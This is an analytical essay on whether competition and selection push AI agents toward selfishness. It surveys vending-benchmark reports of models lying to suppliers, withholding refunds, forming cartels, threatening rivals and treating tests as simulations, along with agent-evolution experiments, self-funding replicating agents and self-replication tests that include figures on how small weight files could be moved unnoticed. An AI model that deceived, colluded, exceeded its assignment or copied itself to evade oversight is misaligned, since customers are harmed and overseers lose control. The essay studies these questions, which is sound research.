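The more honest models did not consistently earn less. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Astra never lied. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-5.5 also behaved well but earned less than half as much as Astra, though it ranked ninth of the 63 models on the leaderboard in September.

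Comparing models from the same developer also gives mixed results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports no deception by Opus 4.8, although the model still fixed prices. Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, but it also made two mistakes unrelated to honesty: it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, which may be partly due to its honesty.

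Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 but still finished behind it in the Arena. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to start a cartel in five games. GPT-5.5, which accepted none of the invitations to join a cartel, also beat it. A cartel raises prices for every member, so starting one doesn't necessarily put an agent ahead of its rivals.

Opus 5 gained little by withholding refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 a game, roughly 1% of the $11,182 Opus 5 made when it ran a machine alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents that $11,182 as though it came from the competition, which makes Opus 5's misconduct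 look more successful than it was.

Lying to suppliers could pay much better. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which was about a quarter lower. The discount followed a specific lie, though an honest agent might have obtained it by bargaining.

Ordinary business skill probably accounts for most of the ranking currently. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, four times what Astra earned, so agents can still gain a lot by buying and stocking better. Once those gains run out, dishonesty could have more effect on which agent ranks first.

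Customers also care about what an agent costs to run. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Astra's lead shrinks from about $1,100 to about $380, well within the uncertainty of the results. A customer could reasonably choose Sol because it is cheaper, and its habit of lying would then spread with it, even if the lies contributed nothing to its success.

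*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending test, notes that final results show little about why an agent succeeded. Andon Labs could measure how much money dishonesty earns by running the same model with and without a strict instruction to be honest and comparing the balances.

### What the simulated shops leave out

In one Arena game, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Outside the simulation, a customer could complain to the bank or warn others, and a court could punish a price cartel. Each simulation also ends after a year, so an agent doesn't carry a bad reputation into the next one. Leaving out these consequences favours misconduct. The result of the earlier calculation about law-breaking agents depended on whether getting caught once hurt one copy of an agent or all of them, and a simulation without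 punishment can't show which would happen.

Penalties might well change how these models behave. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it usually reasoned about the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons. An agent that behaves well to avoid punishment may behave badly when it doesn't expect to be caught.

Many models also recognise that they are in a simulation. In one case Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Recognising the test can also make an agent too cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how the later Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper about the test, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed only small orders and came twelfth. So an agent's conduct in the simulation may be a poor guide to its conduct in a real shop, where it could be more or less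 cautious. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from reality, but nobody has shown the same for AI models.

Real customers can pressure an agent in ways that simulated ones may not. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recalls an earlier experiment in which a Claude agent ran a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal's offices and did almost the opposite of ruthlessly seeking profit. It started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

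Andon Labs also averages only a few runs for each model, usually five or six. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the results as observations, too few to rank the models' trustworthiness with confidence.

### Whether any of this was ambition

El and Zou's models could only write paragraphs, so they had no opportunity to acquire anything. The vending agents could acquire money, but they were told to make as much profit as possible, so no amount would be more than the task required. An agent that lies to earn more for its owner is dishonest, but earning more is still part of its task.

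Some agents sought influence over others. Opus 5 began selling goods wholesale, offered rivals discounts only if they kept to prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described making a competitor dependent on it in a relationship "where I control the supply chain". Hendrycks expects this when he writes about power that serves the owner. But both agents apparently used this influence to raise profits, as they had been instructed to do.

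Opus 5 came closest to ambition when it planned to install a second machine even though its assignment covered only one. But the second machine would have earned money for the same owner, and a plan in one test doesn't establish a lasting tendency.

A better experiment would give the agent a job that can be finished, such as keeping one machine stocked and earning $3,000. The researchers would leave things the job doesn't require within reach, such as an unused credit line, the password to the owner's main account, a second machine, or a server on which the agent could install another copy of itself. They would count how often the agent took them, and repeat the test with quite different jobs. They could also tell the agent halfway through that another model would take over, and see whether it handed over the accounts or tried to keep them.

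To test whether ambition helps an agent spread, an experiment would have to let some agents, chosen at random, keep the excess access they had taken and remove it from the others. Any difference in results would then come from that access. Real owners would decide which agents to renew, some after seeing only the profits and others after also seeing what the agent had taken. The experiment would measure how much excess access improves results, how strongly owners reward better results, and how many owners object once they know about the access.

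Such a study would need many more runs than the vending tests have had. It takes about 200 runs of each model to reliably distinguish one that takes too much in 10% of runs from one that does so in 20%. If each run lasted a full simulated year, 200 runs would cost about $21,000 at GPT-6 Sol's price and about $162,000 at Astra's, so it would make sense to start with jobs that last a simulated week.

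## Experiments with successive generations of language-model agents

The agents in the vending tests left no successors, so those tests couldn't show which conduct becomes more common over generations. Other researchers have built small populations of language-model agents in which the best earners survive or are copied by others. These experiments test Hendrycks's inference that selection leads to selfishness. That inference is open to doubt because selection has also produced vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours, and ants that work for their colony and never breed.

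### How selection can favour helping

Several mechanisms can spread helping behavior even though the helper gives something up. Hendrycks accepts that these mechanisms exist but expects none of them to protect people from AI.

| Route | Why helping spreads | Why it may not protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | The recipient later returns the favour | It works only while people have something to offer, and people seldom trade favours with ravens |
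| Indirect reciprocity | Helpers gain a good reputation, so others help them | A far more capable AI would gain little from people's help |
| Kin selection | The helper's relatives tend to share its helpfulness | People are more closely related to cows than to AIs |
| Group selection | Groups of helpers outcompete selfish groups | Groups made up only of AIs would outcompete groups that include people, unless people add value |

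Under kin selection, helping spreads if r × b > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For two copies of the same model r is 1, so helping spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hendrycks concludes that AIs would favour each other over people. But the rule favours only an agent's own lineage, and models from competing developers need not be kin in this sense just because they are all AIs.

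His reasons also apply mainly to a future in which agents get computing power and copies of themselves from each other. While people still supply both, an agent's customer can offer it more than other agents can.

### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether reputation could make generosity spread. In their game, each of 12 agents starts with 10 units and is told to finish with as many as possible. The agents pair up in each of 12 rounds. One agent in each pair, the donor, can give away any amount, and the other receives double that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles and don't know how many rounds they will play.

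Suppose two agents have 10 units each and the donor gives away 5. The donor now has 5 and the recipient has 20. Together they have gained 5 units, but the donor would have done better to give nothing. In the next round the donor becomes a recipient. If its new partner has 20 units and also gives half, the first donor rises from 5 to 25. The 12 agents finish with 394 units on average if they all give half every time, and with 10 if nobody gives anything.

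If nobody reacted, a free rider that never gave could finish with about 900 units among these givers, while a giver who also received in the last round would have 577. But if donors refuse to help agents that gave nothing in the previous round, the free rider finishes with only 10 or 20 units. In the standard theory, this policy can keep free riders from spreading if q × b > c, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. Because gifts double in this game, q must be greater than one half.

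A donor that refuses to help a free rider may look selfish unless others know whom it refused. Vallinder and Hughes therefore tell each donor what share of its units the recipient gave last time, what the agent it gave to had given the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back. They also say that no two agents meet twice. That is impossible with 12 agents and 12 rounds, but a donor's prompt would rarely show what its partner had once given it, so agents would have little chance to repay favours directly.

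The six agents with the most units survive to the next generation, and six new ones replace the rest. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and scores, then modifies those strategies to create its own. The process continues for ten generations. All agents in a run use the same model, so only the written strategies evolve.

### Three models, three outcomes

On average over five runs, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those based on GPT-4o gave less and less. In Vallinder and Hughes's published examples, a first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40% of its units and a tenth-generation one by giving 62%. For GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

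Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs, although Vallinder and Hughes call the Claude result reliable. The first generation gave 44% and 47% on average in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum of initial generosity. Five runs are too few to establish this, since the three successful runs would have the three most generous first generations one time in ten by chance.

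In another version, donors could spend some of their units to take away twice as many from the recipient. This option raised the Claude agents' final resources, though they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up much poorer. The option made little difference to GPT-4o agents. When donors had information about others from only one round back, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents.

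Selection may not be the main reason for these changes. In the best Claude run, survival favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, this difference between new agents and survivors counts as transmission rather than selection. The models may have shifted the advice toward their own tendencies when they rewrote it.

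### A market that selected for wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, used a control group to separate the effect of selection from bias in how prompts were reworded. In each run, 20 agents answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Every answer, right or wrong, earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. In the control group, the agents to be removed and copied were chosen at random.

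| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy also rose in the control group, perhaps by chance or because of a bias in the rewording. Both markets still ended with accuracy clearly different from the control group's.

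The second market made working problems out expensive, so agents whose prompts discouraged this survived and accuracy fell, even though the market did not reward wrong answers. One late prompt began "You are a silent calculator". Pilgrim and colleagues say that these cheap but useless agents resemble Hendrycks's selfish AIs. But the agents were not ambitious, because they knew nothing about payments or bankruptcy and took nothing beyond what their task required. A customer who checked the answers could have prevented the decline, as the market with fines did.

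### When retaliation protects cooperation

Several other experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting in a single game, but in a repeated game the other player can retaliate.

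Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects forever, and let δ be the chance of another round. You can expect 3/(1 − δ) points if you always cooperate and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) if you always defect, so cooperating gives you more points when δ is above 0.5. When δ is 0.9, cooperating brings 30 points and defecting 14, but when δ is 0.25, cooperating brings 4 and defecting 5.3.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports on seven tournaments in which language models competed with classic strategies and high scorers multiplied. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models mostly kept cooperating, which made them do badly in hostile conditions. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. So few tournaments are weak evidence about the companies' models in general, but they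 show that exploitation can win.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. They then simulated populations of 12 players using these strategies. At each step, a copy of one player replaced another chosen at random, and players with higher scores were more likely to be copied. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude.

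The starting mix strongly affected how often aggression took over. With GPT-4o's standard prompt, aggressive strategies scored 1.81 points a round against each other and 2.09 against cooperative ones. Cooperative strategies scored 1.55 against aggressive ones and 3.00 against each other. Neutral strategies did about as well as cooperative ones. With four players of each kind, an aggressive player therefore averages 2.08 points and a cooperative one 2.47. With eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, both average 1.94, so neither has an advantage. The simulation results are consistent with these averages. Aggression took over in 14% of the evenly mixed populations and 66% of those with an aggressive majority, compared with the 33% and 67% expected if scores had made no difference.

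When Willis and colleagues made players take the opposite of their chosen action 10% of the time, aggressive strategies usually won more often, perhaps because other players could not tell deliberate attacks from mistakes.

Newer models gave similar results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In evenly mixed populations without mistakes, aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. In populations with an aggressive majority and mistakes, they took over in 52% to 77%. A follow-up on four Chinese models, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), found that aggressive strategies took over in at most 23% of runs in evenly mixed populations without mistakes. With the standard prompt, the figure ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for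 DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same outside model turned all the strategies into code, so differences in the four models' coding ability can't explain the gap.

### Selfishness in larger groups

Retaliating against a cheater is harder in a large anonymous group than in a two-player game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The agents played in groups of 4 or 64 and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round. Users tended to copy the choices of higher-scoring users.

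| Game | Users choosing the collective instruction, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% |
| Sharing a resource that can run out | 56% | 19% |

In the public-good game, groups of 4 players reached 65% on a scale from the worst possible total score to the best, while groups of 64 reached only 4%. These figures are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

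Willis and colleagues think group selection helped cooperation survive in the small groups. If half the users choose the collective instruction, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of agents with that instruction. Those groups do well, and other users copy them. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of such agents.

In the public-good game, an agent also loses less by cooperating in a small group. The game doubles each contribution and divides the result equally among all members, so an agent that contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of 4, but only 3% in a group of 64. Group selection may therefore explain only part of the difference.

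### Cooperation that leaves people out

Whether selection favours selfish or cooperative agents depends on the rules of the environment and on the model the agents start with. Changing only the model reversed the trend in the donor game, and changing only the group size made cooperation much rarer in Willis and colleagues' simulations. None of these experiments tests for ambition, because the donors were instructed to collect as many units as they could, and researchers or simulated users specified the aggressive and selfish strategies.

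Hendrycks expects AI agents to cooperate with each other, so their cooperation would not reassure him. He worries that agents will be useful partners to each other while people have nothing to offer them. These experiments cannot test this, because no human takes part and nobody outside the game can lose anything. Vallinder and Hughes raise a related concern, that agents representing different companies could cooperate to fix prices. Some of the vending agents did fix prices, at their customers' expense.

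A small change to the donor game would test whether agents that learn to help each other also avoid harming outsiders. In the current game, when a donor gives 5 units, the recipient gets 10 and no one else loses any. The researchers could instead take the extra 5 from a bystander, such as a customer with a limited account, and tell the agents they are doing so. If each new generation kept giving until the account was empty, selection would have produced agents that help each other even when this harms people.

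## Agents that pay for their own computing and make copies

In the donor game and the simulated markets, researchers decided how many copies a successful agent would leave. In a few other projects, the number depends on how much money the agent earns. An agent that can't pay for its computing stops running, and one that earns enough can pay for another agent like itself. These projects are the nearest thing so far to blind selection among AI agents, and to what Boudry calls feral AI, whose reproduction people no longer control.

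### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power, launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already given $50,000 in Bitcoin to a chatbot called Terminal of Truths, which had also promoted a token that speculators briefly valued at $1 billion. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied Spore.fun by collecting 17,214 posts from its first agent, tracing payments and interviewing the developers.

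Each agent has a language model, a memory, a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. It runs in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. When the agent is created, it issues a meme coin, a token that people buy almost purely to speculate, and promotes it on X. The money it raises pays for its computing. The agent can have offspring if the token's total valuation reaches $500,000, but shuts itself down if that doesn't happen within a set time, such as 14 days.

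A token's valuation is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, not income the agent has received. If there are a billion tokens, one buyer paying $0.0005 for a single token implies a valuation of $500,000. In May 2025 the first agent's token had a valuation of $1.1 million, but the agent's wallet held about $114,000.

The offspring inherit a randomly altered copy of their parent's settings file, which includes how often to post and how to word prompts. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who hold the parent's token also vote on what its children should be like. In Hu and Rong's account, a dead agent's money goes to a common treasury, while in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* it returns to the parent, which would let a parent profit from children that failed.

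The experiment ran for five generations:

| Generation | Agents | Children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

By May 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped running, leaving only the founder. If selection had been producing better fundraisers, later agents should have had more offspring than earlier ones, unless conditions got worse. They did get worse, because the craze for meme coins faded. Fourteen agents are too few to separate the effect of selection from the effect of worse conditions.

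Traders known as snipers were another threat. They watched the parents' wallets and bought up a child's token the moment it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", but the founder survived, so the term probably refers to the first attempt to launch children. The developers then changed the launch procedure twice by hand, and they kept a switch that could end any agent. The project's rule that only AI may create AI was therefore more a goal than a description of how the project ran.

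### Whether the agents' traits mattered

Spore.fun's agents varied, though not always from the intended source. The founder's two children, Adam and Eve, had identical settings, but when a developer proposed adding traits chosen by the community to their offspring, Adam posted that it opposed the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' memories of different conversations on X. Some of these memories came from trolls, who found that an agent would echo an insult if they repeated it often enough.

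It is less clear whether the agents' behavior was inherited. Parents passed their settings to their children, but nobody measured whether children behaved more like their parents than like other agents. The difference between Adam and Eve carried over to their lineages partly because Tong wrote it into the rules. Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, and Eve's would accept proposals from people.

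Fitness varied, but there is little sign that the agents' traits caused the variation. Adam's and Eve's tokens attracted large sums almost as soon as they went on sale, before either agent had done much to earn them. Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced an agent's prospects more than anything in its original design did. Researchers could check this by launching several agents with identical settings in different weeks, and several with different settings in the same week. If the fortunes of the identical agents differed as much as those of the others, the settings would matter very little.

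The founder's survival is also weak evidence of selection, because chance alone can make one lineage dominate and Spore.fun had no control group. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market that charged agents by the length of their answers, one founder's descendants made up 93% of the final population on average. In the control group, where only chance determined the outcome, the leading lineage still reached 32%.

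Attracting money and reproducing was not ambition on the agents' part, because their designers had told them to do both.

### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton*, a software project from early 2026, is meant to earn money through paid work rather than speculation. Its documentation describes it as the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate and evolve without a human. An automaton starts with a wallet and written instructions from its creator, and pays for its computing from its balance. When the balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks, and it stops running if the balance reaches zero.

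A successful automaton can rent another machine, put money in a wallet for its child and write the child's first instructions. The child must then cover its own costs. Automatons can also rewrite much of their own code, but not the three laws that every child receives. The first forbids harming people, including by deception or theft, even if the automaton would otherwise run out of money. The second requires it to earn its money through honest work that others pay for voluntarily. The third forbids it to deceive anyone, though it may keep its plans from strangers. Its creator may inspect every change the automaton makes.

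The laws restrict the automaton but not its users. Conway Research publishes the code under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, so anyone can delete the laws. If a version without them earned more, it could spread like the agent Hendrycks imagines, whose only instruction is not to get caught. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* similarly objects that a constitution is not the same as alignment.

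The survival rule is also less strict than the documentation's comparison to physics suggests. The software includes a command that lets a creator top up an automaton's balance, so one that earns nothing can keep running for as long as somebody is willing to pay. Conway Research, which sells the computing, gets paid whether the money comes from the automaton's customers or its creator.

Automatons could vary a good deal, because their creators write different instructions and the automatons edit themselves. A child inherits the laws and the instructions its parent writes for it. It also receives money from its parent, which complicates any measurement of fitness. A rich parent can give its child a larger balance, so the child can afford a better model for longer and has a better chance of earning. Success would then run in families even if the children inherited no useful trait. A large starting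 balance from a creator could have the same effect.

It is hard to establish what became of the project. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* lists 4,524 stars about three months after the code appeared. Developers use stars to bookmark projects that interest them, so the count measures attention. Neither that listing nor the project's own documentation reports an automaton that covered its costs, or says how many created child agents. Automaton is therefore evidence that people want to build such agents and have written software to do it, but not yet that the agents can support themselves.

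### Six agents with bills to pay

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese research project, gives a better idea of how such agents fare. It ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and one with public weights. They had no assigned task except, in effect, to keep going on a limited budget.

The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to continue before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, one agent sold a collection of its essays to a stranger for $5, a third of a day's allowance. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

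Some of the early costs came from the researchers' own software, which woke an agent every five minutes. The agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The agents' bigger problem was finding paid work. Websites asked for phone numbers or set puzzles meant to keep out bots, and few people responded to what the agents posted. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding problems worth solving for its own survival.

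OpenLife's agents did not reproduce, so selection could at most have removed agents, and the allowance prevented even that. The experiment does bear on ambition, because the researchers removed the original software's instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power, and told the agents they were artificial life. The agents became much more active on their own initiative, but the researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape. The agents did design a scheme for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new machine if its host stopped working. That copy would replace the lost agent rather than add another, and the researchers had asked the agents to survive. People monitored the agents throughout and could stop any of them, so the result may not hold for agents that nobody watches.

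### When a lineage can grow

Suppose an agent earns *r* dollars a day and spends *c*, and that a child needs *K* dollars to start. The agent can pay for a child every

K / (r − c)

days. A lineage grows only if its agents last longer than that on average.

OpenLife's figures, used here as a rough guide, are $15 a day in costs and $600 for a child. An agent earning $20 a day would need 120 days to save for one child. If the cost of running models fell by two-thirds, so that the agent spent $5 a day and a child cost $200, it would need about 13 days. Reproduction would be nine times as fast because the agent's daily surplus would triple and a child would cost a third as much.

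This assumes income stays the same, which it probably wouldn't. A customer can usually rent the same model directly and pay only for the computing, whereas a self-funding agent has to charge enough to cover its idle hours and save for copies of itself. As models get cheaper, customers have even less reason to pay that extra. An honest agent would need something its customers couldn't easily reproduce, such as a good reputation or a large following. Without that, an agent would depend on speculators, donors or theft.

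An agent that pays for its own computing also benefits from spending less, but spending less can make it perform worse, as happened in Pilgrim and colleagues' market that charged by length. The same could happen with real customers, who pay for many kinds of work without checking it closely. An automaton that runs short of money and switches to a weaker model may also earn less as a result and fall further into debt.

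### How far models can copy themselves

Automatons and Spore.fun's agents pass settings, instructions and money to their copies, but not the model they run on. Automatons can run on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whose developers hold the weights. If a developer withdraws a model, every lineage that relies on it has to change at once. An agent that could copy its own model would depend less on developers.

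The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the steps they would need to take to replicate by themselves. Its set of 86 tasks, called RepliBench, covers obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting the model up elsewhere and keeping it running. In its first round of tests in 2025, AISI found that five leading models could do many of the tasks but posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves. They had trouble with identity checks, for example.

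Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI stresses that the improvement came only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI thought models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence that any had tried to replicate without being told to.

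The tests also cover each step separately. AISI uses them mainly to rule out danger, because a model that fails some steps probably can't replicate, while one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four steps and only one attempt at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

Later tests have covered the whole process of replication. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that in tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, agents' success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The target computers were deliberately weak, and Palisade had pointed them out to the agents. In October 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate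 Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Anthropic had also simplified its tests, in part by removing some security steps. The tests suggest that many current models have the skills to replicate, but they don't show that the models could do so against competent defenders or would try unprompted.

Palisade's results are also limited as evidence about heredity. Selection can improve a lineage of copies only if the copier passes on whatever makes it good at copying, and in these tests only the models with public weights did so. The Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, so they set up copies of Qwen, a model with public weights. The copies Claude made were only as capable as Qwen and didn't inherit Claude's skill at copying.

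### The record of computer worms

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network, have been around since the 1980s. Boudry, answering readers of a blog post, calls them a decades-long natural experiment. Malicious software had billions of machines to infect and often changed its form to avoid detection, yet it has neither taken over the internet nor brought down civilisation. Boudry expects runaway AI to end up in the same permanent arms race with the security industry.

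Boudry describes viruses and worms as constantly mutating, although he and Friederich say elsewhere that most computer viruses don't mutate. The two descriptions are consistent if most of the changes are disguises. A worm that scrambles its code to get past a scanner still does the same thing on the next machine. New abilities have mostly come from human programmers, so selection has had little to build on.

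A language model could remove that limit, since it can write working code and adapt its instructions, but its descendants might not evolve. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that an agent which copies its weights exactly leaves no variation in the weights for selection to work on. In experiments with tiny models that made small random changes to their copies, most populations at the highest rate of change died out because the changes broke their ability to reproduce. Twelve survived by independently switching the changes off, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

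Models can also pass on their knowledge by training a new model, but this is slow and loses much of that knowledge. When Hintze tried it with one of the smallest real language models, the new model had about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests after about two days of training on a rented high-end chip. Hintze estimates that producing better copies, with perhaps two thirds of the parent's knowledge, in a population of 100 would take four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. Larger models would need far more computing.

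These results apply less to agents that vary in their instructions or memories, as Spore.fun's did. Hintze also didn't test a model that copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy further, which is how many variants on Hugging Face arise. This would avoid both the harmful random changes and the need to start again, so it seems the most likely way for a self-copying model to keep changing.

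Blind selection could have a mixed effect on ambition, favouring agents that use few resources but keep making copies of themselves. Every processor belongs to someone, as one of Boudry's readers points out, so a runaway agent would have to pay for computing or steal it. An agent that took more than it needed would slow the machine down and draw attention, and selection would tend to remove it. Another reader makes a similar point about viruses that do less harm to the hosts they depend on. But an agent that made extra copies would directly increase its own fitness, because no customer or developer would be deciding which agents to copy.

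### The brakes that cheaper models would weaken

The cost of computing is the limit on these agents most likely to weaken. OpenLife's agents ran out of money at prices that will probably fall, and an agent that costs a few cents a day could keep running for a long time on very small earnings or a donation.

Cheaper models are usually also smaller, which would weaken a second limit on copying, the risk of being detected during the transfer. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* cites the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would almost certainly get an agent caught. At 100 megabits a second, that transfer would take more than two hours. Stored at 4 bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes and would transfer in 20 minutes. A model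 with seven billion weights would take less than five minutes.

For now, models that small mostly lack the skill to replicate themselves. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (weights) struggled to complete the whole process. Hintze asked a range of models to write a program that could reproduce itself through training, and the smallest to succeed had 27 billion. But small models have been catching up with older large ones, so this limitation is unlikely to offer protection for long.

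Cheaper models would only partly reduce agents' dependence on providers. An agent that can run on an ordinary computer doesn't need an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither company could switch it off. It would still need electricity, a network connection and somewhere to run. To earn money, it would also need a way to take payment and reach customers. It would still be subject to the rules of any platform it used. X limited Spore.fun's agents to 2,400 posts a day and could suspend them, however well their processors protected them from interference.

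It also doesn't make a well-defended computer easier to break into, unless small models become better at hacking too. Defenders can also use cheap models to find weaknesses and repair them first. They have the advantage of being allowed on the machine, but they have to persuade its owner to install the repair. The history of worms suggests that this is often the slowest step.

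## AI companies under competition: safety commitments kept and dropped

Agents that support and copy themselves are still rare. For now, a handful of companies decide which leading models to train, release and retire. Boudry and Friederich answer the selection argument by saying that people control which systems continue, so their answer depends heavily on how these companies behave. The companies also compete with each other, and if competition removes the cautious ones or makes them less cautious, human control over models will offer less protection than it seems to.

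### How firms can be selected

*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, treats routines rather than firms as the thing that spreads, because firms rarely produce new firms. A routine is a firm's regular way of doing something, such as setting prices or testing a product before launch. New staff learn routines from colleagues, so a firm tends to do next year what it did this year, which provides heredity. Variation comes from firms looking for new routines, especially when the old ones stop bringing in enough money.

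A routine can spread because a profitable firm that uses it grows to make up more of the industry, or because other firms copy it. Staff who leave to start a company can also take routines with them, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic presumably did.

Competition can select among companies even if none of them fails. Suppose two AI companies start with equal sales. One tests its models for longer and grows by 40% a year, while the other grows by 50%. After five years both are much larger, but the more careful company's share of their combined sales has fallen from 50% to 41%.

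### Why more rivals make caution harder

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety. The paper derives the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of caution. Extra teams and enmity between teams can both make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

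A much simpler game, with invented numbers, shows how an extra rival can make haste the better choice. Each team is either careful or hasty. A careful team's AI has a 95% chance of being safe and a hasty team's has an 80% chance, but a hasty team is twice as likely to finish first as any one careful team. A team scores 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 0.5 if a rival does, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster.

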